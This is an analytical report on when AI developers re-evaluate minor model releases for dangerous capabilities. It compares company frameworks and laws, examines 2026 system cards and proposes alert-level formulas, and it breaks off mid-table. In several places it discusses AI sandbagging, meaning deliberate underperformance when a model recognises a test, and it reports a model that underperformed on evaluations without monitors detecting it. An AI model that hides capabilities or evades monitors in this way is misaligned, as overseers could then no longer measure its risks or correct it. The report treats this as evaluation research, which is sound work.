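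A change in the filter could easily look like a gain in capability. On a hypothetical test of ordinary biology questions, Opus 5.5 would score 60% without a filter. If the filter let through 37.3% of the questions one week and 56.7% the next, the score would rise from 22% to 34% with the same weights. An outside tester should record blocked requests separately from wrong answers, or ask the developer for access without the filter.

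### Weak elicitation and awareness of being tested

Capability scores are lower bounds, so a chart tracks changes in capability accurately only if the gap between the score and the model's full ability stays the same. Suppose the best available methods would get 55% from the baseline and 63% from a new release. If the developer's ordinary set-up got 50% and 52%, the chart would show a gain of 2 points when the real one was 8. This can happen when a developer spends weeks adapting its tools to a new generation and then reuses them unchanged for the updates. If the developer instead improves its methods and doesn't rerun the baseline with them, the chart will overstate the new release's gain.

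A model may also do worse because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this sandbagging when it is deliberate. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz raised sandbagging as a possible reason for the newer model's slightly lower biology results. The evidence for this is weak, because a small fall on tests of this size could easily be noise, and a model can recognise a test without deliberately doing worse on it.

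If awareness does lower scores, though, neither pairing nor anchoring will correct for it, because the newer model is more aware than the baseline. The one-sided CUSUM chart won't flag the drop either, because it is designed to ignore falls. A developer should investigate an unexplained fall on a dangerous-capability test, especially when the model has improved at everything else.

Item response theory can help spot such a fall, because it predicts a model's score on one test from its results on the others. If the newest release in the example scored 80% on test A instead of the predicted 92%, the shortfall would be about ten times the standard error of a 500-task test. The developer could then check the records of failed attempts for refusals, broken tools and remarks about being tested. A shortfall could also mean that the model is weaker in that field, and this method would miss a model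 that held back equally on every test.

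## What company frameworks and laws say about re-evaluation

Re-evaluation triggers are rules, set in advance, for when a developer must repeat the full evaluation. Without them, a developer can measure every release and still have no duty to act on the results. Most triggers are in policies that the companies wrote themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published such a policy.

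The three most relevant policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic's is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's is at version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to it on 1 September 2026, when the company rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework because the company needed a broader approach to its next models.

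In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

| Document | What triggers a new assessment | What the change is measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Three to six months since the last report, or a "significantly more capable" model | All models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public |
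| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | The threshold itself; no stated reference for incremental updates |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | A material gain that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk | The last version that had a full assessment |
| OpenAI, rules for the EU | Grounds to believe the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, plus a check every six months | For the six-month check, the last update of the model's report |

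### Anthropic's compute-and-time rule

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, the company admitted finishing its latest round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

The last version of the old rule is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). A model needed a full evaluation if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had received one. Either of two conditions was enough:

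- Its performance on automated tests in risky fields had risen by the equivalent of four times the effective compute.
- Six months of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated.

Effective compute measures a gain in performance by the extra training compute that would have produced it. If better training methods make a model perform as well as one trained with four times the compute, its effective compute has quadrupled. Anthropic called the measure an open research question. It tracked fine-tuning improvements by calendar time because it had no good way to estimate how much they added.

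A model below both limits needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order a full evaluation. If a model was just below a threshold, leaving less room for error, the officer could also restrict further training to less than the usual fourfold increase so that the next evaluation came sooner.

Because both conditions were measured from the last full evaluation, small gains could add up until they triggered another. Anthropic aimed to finish the new evaluation within about a month of reaching a limit. At one release every 16 days, a developer could release one or two more models in that time.

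### What replaced it

Version 3.0 dropped this rule in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Its other reasons were slow government action and future safeguards that no company could put in place alone.

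These are reasons for rewriting the whole policy, and the announcement gives no separate reason for dropping the compute-and-time rule. Anthropic may have dropped it partly because its purpose was to help show that a model was still safely below a threshold. Showing this mattered less for basic biological weapons once Anthropic put stronger safeguards in place in May 2025. It still matters for higher thresholds, such as the ability to help create novel weapons.

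Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model that is publicly available on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication, and includes capability evaluations for each model. Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. A model released just after the chosen date might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months. At one release every 16 days, about 13 models could come out in that time. Anthropic still publishes system cards between reports, but the policy does not require them to contain a full evaluation.

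Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. A similar rule gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

The earlier analysis can be in a Risk Report, a system card or another public document. If every minor release has a system card that discusses these risks, each one also becomes part of the reference for the next. In the ten-release example, no release would be significantly more capable than its predecessor, so the second rule would never apply and the model would get a new assessment only when the next Risk Report was due.

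Anthropic has used a fixed reference model before. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". It says it published the first report under that promise in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. Under a rule like this, gains spread over ten releases still count in full because each model is compared with Opus 4.5.

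### OpenAI's plausible chance

OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report (OpenAI's account of how its protections limit a particular danger) already addresses the risks. The test depends on how close the model is to the threshold, not on how much it has changed since the last release. Taken literally, it would cover the tenth release in the example, and probably the eighth and ninth, however little each improved on the one before.

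But OpenAI can judge what is plausible only if it knows roughly how close the model is to the threshold. It may not know if the model's last scores on the relevant tests are several releases old.

The framework gives four examples of deployments it covers:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company
- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
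- significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it
- incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

A distilled model is trained to imitate another, usually larger, model. The last example matters most for minor releases, but it is also the narrowest. A developer that plans a one-point gain for each update would never see an unexpected gain. OpenAI also does not specify which earlier model to use for the comparison.

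Under a footnote in OpenAI's framework, models fine-tuned or distilled from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. If OpenAI applied this to each release in turn, a whole series of models could go without additional measures because the first was below the threshold. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework, decides whether the framework covers a model.

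OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every covered model before release. It calls its slower studies "deep dives", which can include expert attempts to misuse the model, evaluations by outside groups and laboratory trials. OpenAI introduced this division in its 2025 framework because models were coming out more often. It promised periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests were still valid, but did not specify how often it would do them.

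### Google DeepMind's last full assessment

Google DeepMind conducts a full evaluation, which it calls a critical capability assessment, before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another if it has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, and Google DeepMind believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

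Google DeepMind measures this change from "the last checkpoint subject to a critical capability assessment" (a checkpoint is a saved version of the model). This baseline is fixed, so the tenth release in the example counts as ten points better, not one.

The company checks for such changes at various checkpoints after a round of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data. It considers where the model came from, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests but does not have to.

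Google DeepMind also sets alert levels, which it calls alert thresholds. An alert level is a score or other sign below the capability threshold that leads to closer study when a model reaches it. It should be low enough that a model can't go from below the alert level to the capability threshold between two full evaluations. In the ten-release example, if the next full evaluation is ten releases away, the alert level has to be at least ten points below the capability threshold.

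If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust the alert level. It may also change the alert level after a model reaches it, if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the threshold. One such change can be sensible, for example if the first level was too cautious. But the framework doesn't limit how many times the level can be raised, and a level that rises with every release would miss slow growth, just as a moving baseline would.

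### The EU code

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A developer that signs it records its risk assessment in a Model Report and has to keep the report up to date.

OpenAI commits to carrying out a new risk assessment and then updating the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". It gives three examples: further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

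OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code's Appendix 2.2.

The second exception made sense when new models were rare, because it saved work on a report that would soon be outdated. A developer that releases a better model every 16 days could use the exception at every six-month check. The next model may get its own full report, but if the developer treats that model as an update to the existing one, the old report could stay in place much longer.

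The third exception is stricter about which model a new release is compared with. Under Appendix 2.2, developers compare the new model with a safe reference model, which must have completed the full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code was published. The new model may not score higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. Developers may ignore minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Qualifying for this exception does not make a release a reference model for the next one, because each release must be similar to a model that meets the conditions for a reference model.

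Lighter evaluations are meant to cover the time between full assessments. OpenAI lists two triggers for them: the release of an updated model, and any reason to believe that a model's risks may have materially changed. However, OpenAI writes only that it "may from time to time" run them, so its framework does not guarantee one for every minor release.

### US state laws and the White House accord

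California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a "new or substantially modified frontier model", according to the National Law Review. Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks. The law leaves them to explain in that framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. A company can thus define the trigger itself, and if its definition considers only the latest update, a series of small changes would not trigger a new report.

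Anthropic lists New York's RAISE Act, SB 53 and the EU code as rules that require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Publication makes the companies' rules easier to compare and criticise, but how well this approach works for minor releases depends on what each company writes in its framework.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could check whether a company followed its own triggers for re-evaluation, and the standards could add new ones.

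How much an audit helps depends on its scope. Anthropic promises an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its reports on time, but not that it was right to consider a particular release no more dangerous than the last.

### What each kind of trigger catches

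Different signs of change trigger these rules. The examples below again use a baseline score of 50%, a threshold of 60% and one release every 16 days.

A compute trigger like Anthropic's old one catches growth that comes from additional training, even when it builds up over small updates. If each release raises effective compute by 15%, the tenth has about 4.05 times the baseline's compute and needs a full evaluation, although no single update came close to a fourfold increase. The trigger would miss a series of ten releases that keep the same weights and each gain a point from better tools or longer reasoning. None of the three current company policies has such a trigger, although Google DeepMind considers a model's size. Compute thresholds now matter mainly in the laws, where they help determine which models the rules cover.

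A re-evaluation rule based on elapsed time works whatever the cause of the gain. If each release gains one point, the model reaches the threshold on day 160, and a six-month rule triggers a full evaluation about three weeks later. A three-month rule would detect the crossing at about the same time, because at its first evaluation, around day 91, the model would score 55%, still below the threshold, though that result would be a useful warning. Fast growth is harder to catch. If three releases gain 4 points each, the model passes the threshold on day 48, and the six-month evaluation comes four and a half months too late.

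Anthropic's one rule that depends on the pace of progress is part of its capability threshold for automated research, and does not trigger re-evaluation. The threshold is reached if AI progress runs at double both its expected pace and the fastest pace sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, and the doubling plausibly comes largely from automated research. A developer whose releases keep adding one point each, but start arriving twice as often because AI is doing the research, could meet this condition. If the pace stays constant, no number of releases will meet it. In version 3.4, Anthropic confirmed that constant or slowing progress does not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI. The threshold is also reached if models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

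Triggers based on test scores can catch both fast and slow growth if they use a fixed baseline. Google DeepMind's rule would eventually respond to ten one-point gains if the tests measure the right ability. But if the developer instead trains each release a little more on laboratory work, the model may become much better at working out why experiments fail while its scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge stay the same. A trigger based on general benchmarks would miss this improvement across the whole series of releases, and so would a dangerous-capability test that the model had already saturated.

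Other triggers are based on new tools or access. One release might give the model a web browser, the next a command line, and a third might let customers fine-tune it. OpenAI's framework names fine-tuning and significant new features among the changes that can require a new assessment, so it would probably catch this series. It could miss ten releases that each let the model work 10% longer on a task, because no single increase looks significant, even though together they let the model work about 2.6 times as long.

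New information about threats can trigger re-evaluation by revealing a danger that the developer's own tests missed. For example, three updates might each appear harmless until a security researcher publishes a scaffold that makes the latest one far better at breaking into networks. Google DeepMind uses outside evaluations and monitoring after release in its risk assessments, and OpenAI promises to reassess its evaluations as elicitation methods improve. This trigger depends on somebody finding the danger and the developer hearing about it. If updates gradually make a model useful for biological weapons and the people who notice keep quiet, this trigger won't lead to a new evaluation.

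### Standards of proof

None of the three companies sets a statistical standard for deciding whether a release has changed enough to need a full evaluation. Their policies don't specify a number of runs, a false-alarm rate, statistical power or a margin in percentage points. Anthropic's fourfold rule set a threshold for the size of the change, but not for how certain the estimate had to be.

OpenAI wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall", which in statistics means that most alarms are correct and that the tests catch most real threshold crossings, but it doesn't specify how high either should be. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The EU code's negligible margin of error is a limit in principle, but developers still have to decide what counts as negligible and how many tasks they need to measure a margin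 that small.

Anthropic's first policy included a numerical safety buffer. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute away from a threshold. The company later admitted that its evaluations in one field had not been designed to establish that buffer, and it removed the requirement in October 2024. It argued that evaluation science was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. That is a reasonable objection to one universal number, but a developer can still measure the noise in its own tests and publish the smallest gain those tests can detect.

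Without such a standard, a developer can read the same result in two ways. The earlier 500-task comparison, for example, neither established a gain nor ruled out a 5-point gain. A developer that required proof of a material increase would skip the full evaluation, while one that considered 5 points material and required proof that there was no material increase would have to test further.

Companies have been more cautious about the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show, after a full evaluation, that the model was far enough below it. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. But this caution applies only once a company is assessing a model against the threshold. Companies do not face the same burden of proof when they decide whether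 a minor release needs a full evaluation, so an inconclusive comparison can be enough to skip the tests in which doubt would count against the model.

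## What developers tested at their 2026 minor releases

OpenAI's releases between July and November 2026 show how one developer used the discretion its framework allows. OpenAI's highest ratings rose in two of the three risk areas in just over four months.

| Release | Biology | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (July) | High | High | Below High |
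| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna (August update) | High | High | Below High, tests not run |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | High | Critical | High |

### GPT-5.6 in July and August

OpenAI fully evaluated the July models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) devotes about 11 pages each to capability tests for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI found that Sol and Terra could discover vulnerabilities and write pieces of exploits (programs that use a vulnerability to break in), but could not carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves.

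OpenAI released the update four weeks later and gave it the same three ratings after far fewer tests. The August card is 28 pages long, and the July card has more pages than that on capability tests alone.

OpenAI ran no self-improvement tests in August because, it said, Sol had "similar capabilities to July release across several intelligence evaluations", and July's Sol was below High. OpenAI did not name those evaluations in its explanation or say how large a difference it would have counted as similar. General tests may also miss the relevant skills. The July self-improvement tests, which OpenAI used again in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), include finding bugs in its research experiments. A little extra training could make a model better at that without improving its general scores much.

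OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests on near-final versions of the August models, not the released ones. It argued that it had added no training designed to advance cyber capabilities between those versions and the release. That rules out an intended gain, but training in general programming can also make a model better at hacking.

OpenAI kept the August models below Critical on the grounds that they were similar to July's, but the published results give readers little way to check this. The card contains no result for VulnLMP, the one Critical-level test OpenAI listed, in which models look for vulnerabilities in widely used software and write working exploits. It also has no results for three other tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The table of simulated network attacks compares the August models with GPT-5.5 and older models, but not with July's. Sol scored 97.06% on the High-level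 test of hacking puzzles, which leaves almost no room to show a further gain.

In biology, OpenAI skipped the third Critical-level test because its result could no longer change the majority. The test uses AAV, a virus common in gene therapy. The model predicts how well altered versions of the virus's shell will package their contents, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings.

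The decision was logically sound, but the skipped test, AAV, was the one on which July's Sol had come closest to the threshold, scoring 0.529 against 0.600. On the other two, Sol had scored 7.6% against a threshold of 30% and 13.7% against 90%. Four weeks after the update, OpenAI announced that it was retiring the two tests it had relied on in August. It kept the AAV test, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528, so there is no sign that the August models had made a large gain on that test.

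The card also uses two reference models. OpenAI compared the August models' behaviour with that of GPT-5.5 Instant, because they replaced it in ChatGPT, but took their capability ratings from the July release. The change for ChatGPT's users was much larger than the comparison with July suggests. On HealthBench Professional, a test of help for clinicians, August's Sol scored 54.0, compared with 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant.

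### Scores that jump between models

The two retired biology tests show how erratic a series of dangerous-capability scores can be. The protein-binding test gives the model four attempts and five candidate proteins designed to attach to the same site on a target, only one of which does. In the DNA test, the model designs sequences that should bind strongly to proteins that control genes, and its score is how often it beats a freely available design program.

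| Model | Protein binding (threshold 30%) | DNA design (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.6% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 11.3% |

The DNA scores are fairly stable. With 550 tasks, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so the July, August and September scores are indistinguishable.

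The protein scores are harder to explain. The data cover 492 sites on 43 target proteins. If each site were an independent task, the fall from July to August would be about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance, and the fall from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would be about 3.5, which is unlikely to be chance. But if tasks for the same protein tend to succeed or fail together, the test has closer to 43 independent tasks than 492, and even the larger fall could be chance. OpenAI published no standard errors for these scores.

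OpenAI later found a flaw in the test. It had not told the models how many of the five candidates were correct, but some interim versions inferred that only one was, because a variable name contained "single_true". With one correct candidate, a model that guesses at random will pick it at least once in four attempts 59% of the time. That rate is almost twice the threshold and requires no knowledge of biology.

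None of this affected the August rating, because every score was far below 30%. Noise matters when a score is close to its threshold. If the threshold had been 5%, both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed and the newer GPT-6 Astra would have failed.

The results for one of the simulated networks, Firewall Evasion, were even odder. In this scenario, the model has to use a known vulnerability to steal an administrator's credentials and then change the network's rules. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3 Codex passed, GPT-5.4 failed, GPT-5.5 passed and August's GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

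The scoring rule could produce this pattern without any change in ability. One success in 16 trials counts as a pass, so a model that succeeds 4.2% of the time passes in half of all test rounds. A fail is also weak evidence of inability, since a model with a true success rate of 17% will fail all 16 trials about 5% of the time. Because a pass could mean anywhere from one success to 16, OpenAI could make the test much more informative, without running more trials, by publishing the number of successes.

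A single scenario can also change the overall pass rate substantially. August's Sol passed 83.3% of the scenarios and GPT-5.5 passed 92.3%. The whole difference comes from Firewall Evasion and one scenario for which Sol has no result.

### A new generation in September

GPT-6 Astra, a major release, became the reference for the minor releases that followed. Before releasing it, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber capabilities as High.

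OpenAI replaced much of its test set for Astra. It retired VulnLMP, and it also retired both of its High-level cybersecurity tests because they were saturated. On a new internal test of breaking out of restricted software environments, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. A difference that large is convincing even with only 22 targets. Irregular, a security company, found a similar gap on its own set of 226 challenges, where Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

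OpenAI's staff also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way to break into it, without expert advice. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical based on these results together.

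The biology results show how a change in refusals can look like a change in ability. On the 60-question test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63.3% correctly, below the 80% threshold. OpenAI then counted all refusals as correct, as it had for earlier models, which added 16 questions and raised the score to 90%. A model that refuses more often gets a higher adjusted score even if its ability hasn't changed, and OpenAI attributed the largest jumps mostly to its safety training. The virology test had also shrunk from 350 questions to 322, so its August and September scores are not strictly comparable either.

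OpenAI added three tests for biology at the Critical level, based on unpublished laboratory data. Astra scored below the threshold on all three and on the AAV test. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the new tests, which allows later releases to be compared with an older model.

In AI self-improvement, Astra solved 32 of the 41 research bugs (78.05%), which OpenAI judged to be below its indicative threshold for High. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%, so this test alone could detect only a large improvement in a later model.

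### Updates and addenda in October

Several smaller releases came out in October. The index of recent cards in OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists an addendum for an update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October, 22 days after the previous Luna update.

The behaviour tests for these releases are broad. The card for the 7 October update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna covers forbidden content, jailbreaks, health advice, factual errors and obedience to restrictions. The addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra has a similar range. One of its tests uses hacking tasks to measure conduct rather than ability. OpenAI gives the model difficult exploit-writing problems along with a planted chance to misbehave, and checks whether the model declines it.

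OpenAI published Terra's results as an addendum to the Astra card, although Terra is a cheaper grade of model. A developer can reasonably refer to an earlier, full evaluation if the new model is weaker at everything that matters, because it then cannot be closer to a threshold. But the new model has to be weaker in each risk area, and a cheaper model may have had more training in one field. A developer that relies on this argument should run at least one test per risk area on both models.

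OpenAI concentrated its testing of GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for life-science research, on biology, where a gain was most likely. Its addendum lists eight biology tests, including all four that OpenAI used for Astra at the Critical level. The addendum's sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement list no individual tests.

Another shortcut is to reuse test results between models that differ only in computing power. GPT-5.5 Pro has the same weights as GPT-5.5 but works on several lines of reasoning in parallel. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI treats the ordinary model's results as strong proxies for Pro's and tests Pro separately where the extra computing power could change the risk. The table above suggests this is sensible for some tests, since the two versions scored 0.4% and 0.0% on protein binding, and 13.8% and 16.5% on DNA design. Long hacking tasks may be different,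 because parallel attempts can turn an occasional success into a reliable one.

### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High in AI self-improvement

On 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that it is "the first model we are deploying externally" to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. This wording leaves open whether a model used only inside the company had met the threshold earlier. Internal use would matter more for self-improvement than for other risk areas, because a developer would use a model that can do AI research mainly on its own projects.

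OpenAI assessed all three areas separately in the GPT-6.2 card instead of carrying over the September rating. It based the self-improvement rating on a set of tests specifically for the High threshold and presented other self-improvement results as informational. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of OpenAI's cards, credited the company with "admitting this rather than dodging" but doubted that its extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

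In biology, by contrast, SecureBio found mixed changes and no distinct improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the group's virology test, roughly 3 points more than GPT-6 Astra, but did worse on two other knowledge tests. The virology gain is uncertain because SecureBio tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same underlying model but different safeguards, and their scores ranged from about 59% to 62%, a spread about as large as the gain itself. The scores also exclude refused questions, so variants that refuse different questions are scored on slightly different sets of questions.

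OpenAI also added biology tests that no earlier card had used. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory ones. In one, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. Such tests can reveal abilities that older ones miss, but they can show a change between releases only if OpenAI also runs them on earlier models.

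The November case shows that a release numbered as a revision can cross a threshold. OpenAI ran the tests and published the result, so the case isn't evidence that a crossing can go unnoticed. GPT-6.2 Astra is also a borderline case of a minor release.

GPT-6.2 Astra gained about 5 points over its predecessor on a general test of professional work, and its biology results were roughly flat. A developer could have called those results similar. If OpenAI had done so and applied the reasoning it used in August, it would have skipped the self-improvement tests and carried over a rating that was no longer correct. The August explanation set no limit that would have prevented this.

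### The argument over lighter assessments

Developers have good reasons not to repeat every test. The most informative tests are slow and need experts, as the browser attack shows, and a team that is always testing has little time to improve its tests. Anthropic made the same argument when it lengthened its evaluation interval.

New test results could have changed OpenAI's obligations only if they showed Critical capability in biology or cybersecurity, or High capability in AI self-improvement. The August models already had the safeguards that OpenAI requires at High in biology and cybersecurity, so a further gain within that level would not have led to new ones.

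That argument supports running fewer tests but keeping those for thresholds the models have not yet reached. In August, OpenAI ran all four High-level biology tests, although it was already treating the models as High. It cut back mainly on tests for thresholds the models had not reached. It skipped a Critical-level biology test, published no result for the Critical-level cybersecurity test and ran no self-improvement tests. With the same budget, it could have dropped some of the High-level tests and kept these.

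Anthropic ran its automated dangerous-capability tests on Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 but left out the slower work with experts. The compute-and-time rule then in force did not require any new testing, because the update was not a large enough advance over Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind's framework also allows lighter tests like these between full evaluations but does not require them. Automated tests would probably have caught a change as large as the one AISI found in the later version of Mythos Preview, but that version had no new version number to prompt testing.

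Critics object that lighter assessments depend too much on the developer's own judgement of what has changed. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, some complained that the GPT-5.4 system card did not cover it. Mowshowitz expects evaluations in general to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra gives some support to this worry by reporting that, when OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the monitors detecting it. There is no evidence that a released model has hidden a capability in this way. But a developer that infers a model's dangerous abilities from a few general scores has fewer chances to notice an inconsistency than one that runs the full set of evaluations.

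Minor releases can also lose safeguards. SecureBio has a test in which an agent tries to get around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request, even without OpenAI's external biological filters. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without those filters refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported this four days after getting access, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had blocked every request throughout, so ordinary users could not have gotten this help. Comparing general capability scores would not have revealed the problem, because the change was in which requests the model refused.

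### Whether a crossing has been missed

None of these OpenAI cards reports that an earlier model had crossed a threshold without the company noticing. This is only weak evidence that no model did, because someone would have to run the missing tests on the old model to discover a missed crossing. Developers have little commercial reason to test a model they have already replaced.

Later results make it unlikely that the August update reached High in AI self-improvement undetected. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra did meaningfully better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding research bugs but was still below High. The August models were similar to July's Sol on general tests, so they would have needed a large gain specific to self-improvement to reach a level that Astra did not. OpenAI could settle the question by running its self-improvement tests on the stored August models.

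## How to set a re-evaluation trigger

OpenAI gave no threshold in August for what counted as similar. Before seeing any results, a developer can choose a score that triggers a full evaluation and list the changes that trigger one regardless of the score.

### The alert level

The alert level has to leave the developer enough time to notice that a model is improving, run the full evaluation and prepare stronger safeguards before the model reaches the capability threshold. A simple formula is

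alert level = threshold − growth per release × (detection delay + lead time) − elicitation allowance

- The detection delay is the number of releases between a real change and the alarm.
- The lead time is the number of releases that come out while the developer runs the full evaluation and prepares safeguards.
- The elicitation allowance is the number of points that better prompts, tools or scaffolds could add to the developer's own score.

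No company is known to use this formula, but most of its parts come from published proposals. The online post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends a safety buffer in case the developer's elicitation is weak, and says the buffer should sometimes also give months of warning or allow for later advances in elicitation. Google DeepMind's alert levels allow for capability growth between full evaluations, and the formula adds an allowance for the detection delay.

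In the ten-release example, the threshold is 60%, each release adds one point, and the CUSUM chart takes about four releases to detect the growth. If the full evaluation and the safeguards take a month, two more releases come out in the meantime. With 3 points for weak elicitation, the alert level is

60 − 1 × (4 + 2) − 3 = 51

Suppose the chart starts counting at 51% and raises the alarm four releases later, at 55%. The developer is ready two releases after that, when the model scores 57% in the developer's own tests and someone with better tools could get 60%. Since the baseline already scores 50%, the developer has only one point to spare from the start.

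Even that is optimistic, because the chart has only about a 73% chance of raising the alarm by the fourth release. Allowing five releases increases the chance to 97%, but it lowers the alert level to 50%, which is the baseline's score. The developer also can't rely on a single score above 51%, since an unchanged model averaging 50% would exceed that in about a quarter of runs.

The table shows how the alert level depends on the developer's choices and the pace of progress. The delays are for the CUSUM chart without noise.

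| Situation | Growth per release | Detection delay | Lead time | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-release example | 1 point | 4 | 2 | 51% |
| Four runs per release | 1 point | 3 | 2 | 52% |
| Nine runs per release | 1 point | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| Full evaluation and safeguards twice as fast | 1 point | 4 | 1 | 52% |
| No new release until they are finished | 1 point | 4 | 0 | 53% |
| Growth twice as fast | 2 points | 3 | 2 | 47% |
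| Growth twice as fast, four runs per release | 2 points | 2 | 2 | 49% |

Faster growth has the largest effect, and the developer can only estimate growth from past releases. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If a developer had measured growth of one point per release before such a change, its alert level should now be between 45% and 49%. The estimate covers general capabilities, and a particular dangerous capability may grow faster or more slowly. A developer should therefore recalculate the growth term after every full evaluation and choose a figure near the top of the plausible range.

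### Four triggers

An alert level works only for gains that the test can measure. To catch other gains, a developer can combine four triggers and run a full evaluation when any one of them applies. The numbers in the table are illustrative values for the ten-release example.

| Trigger | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
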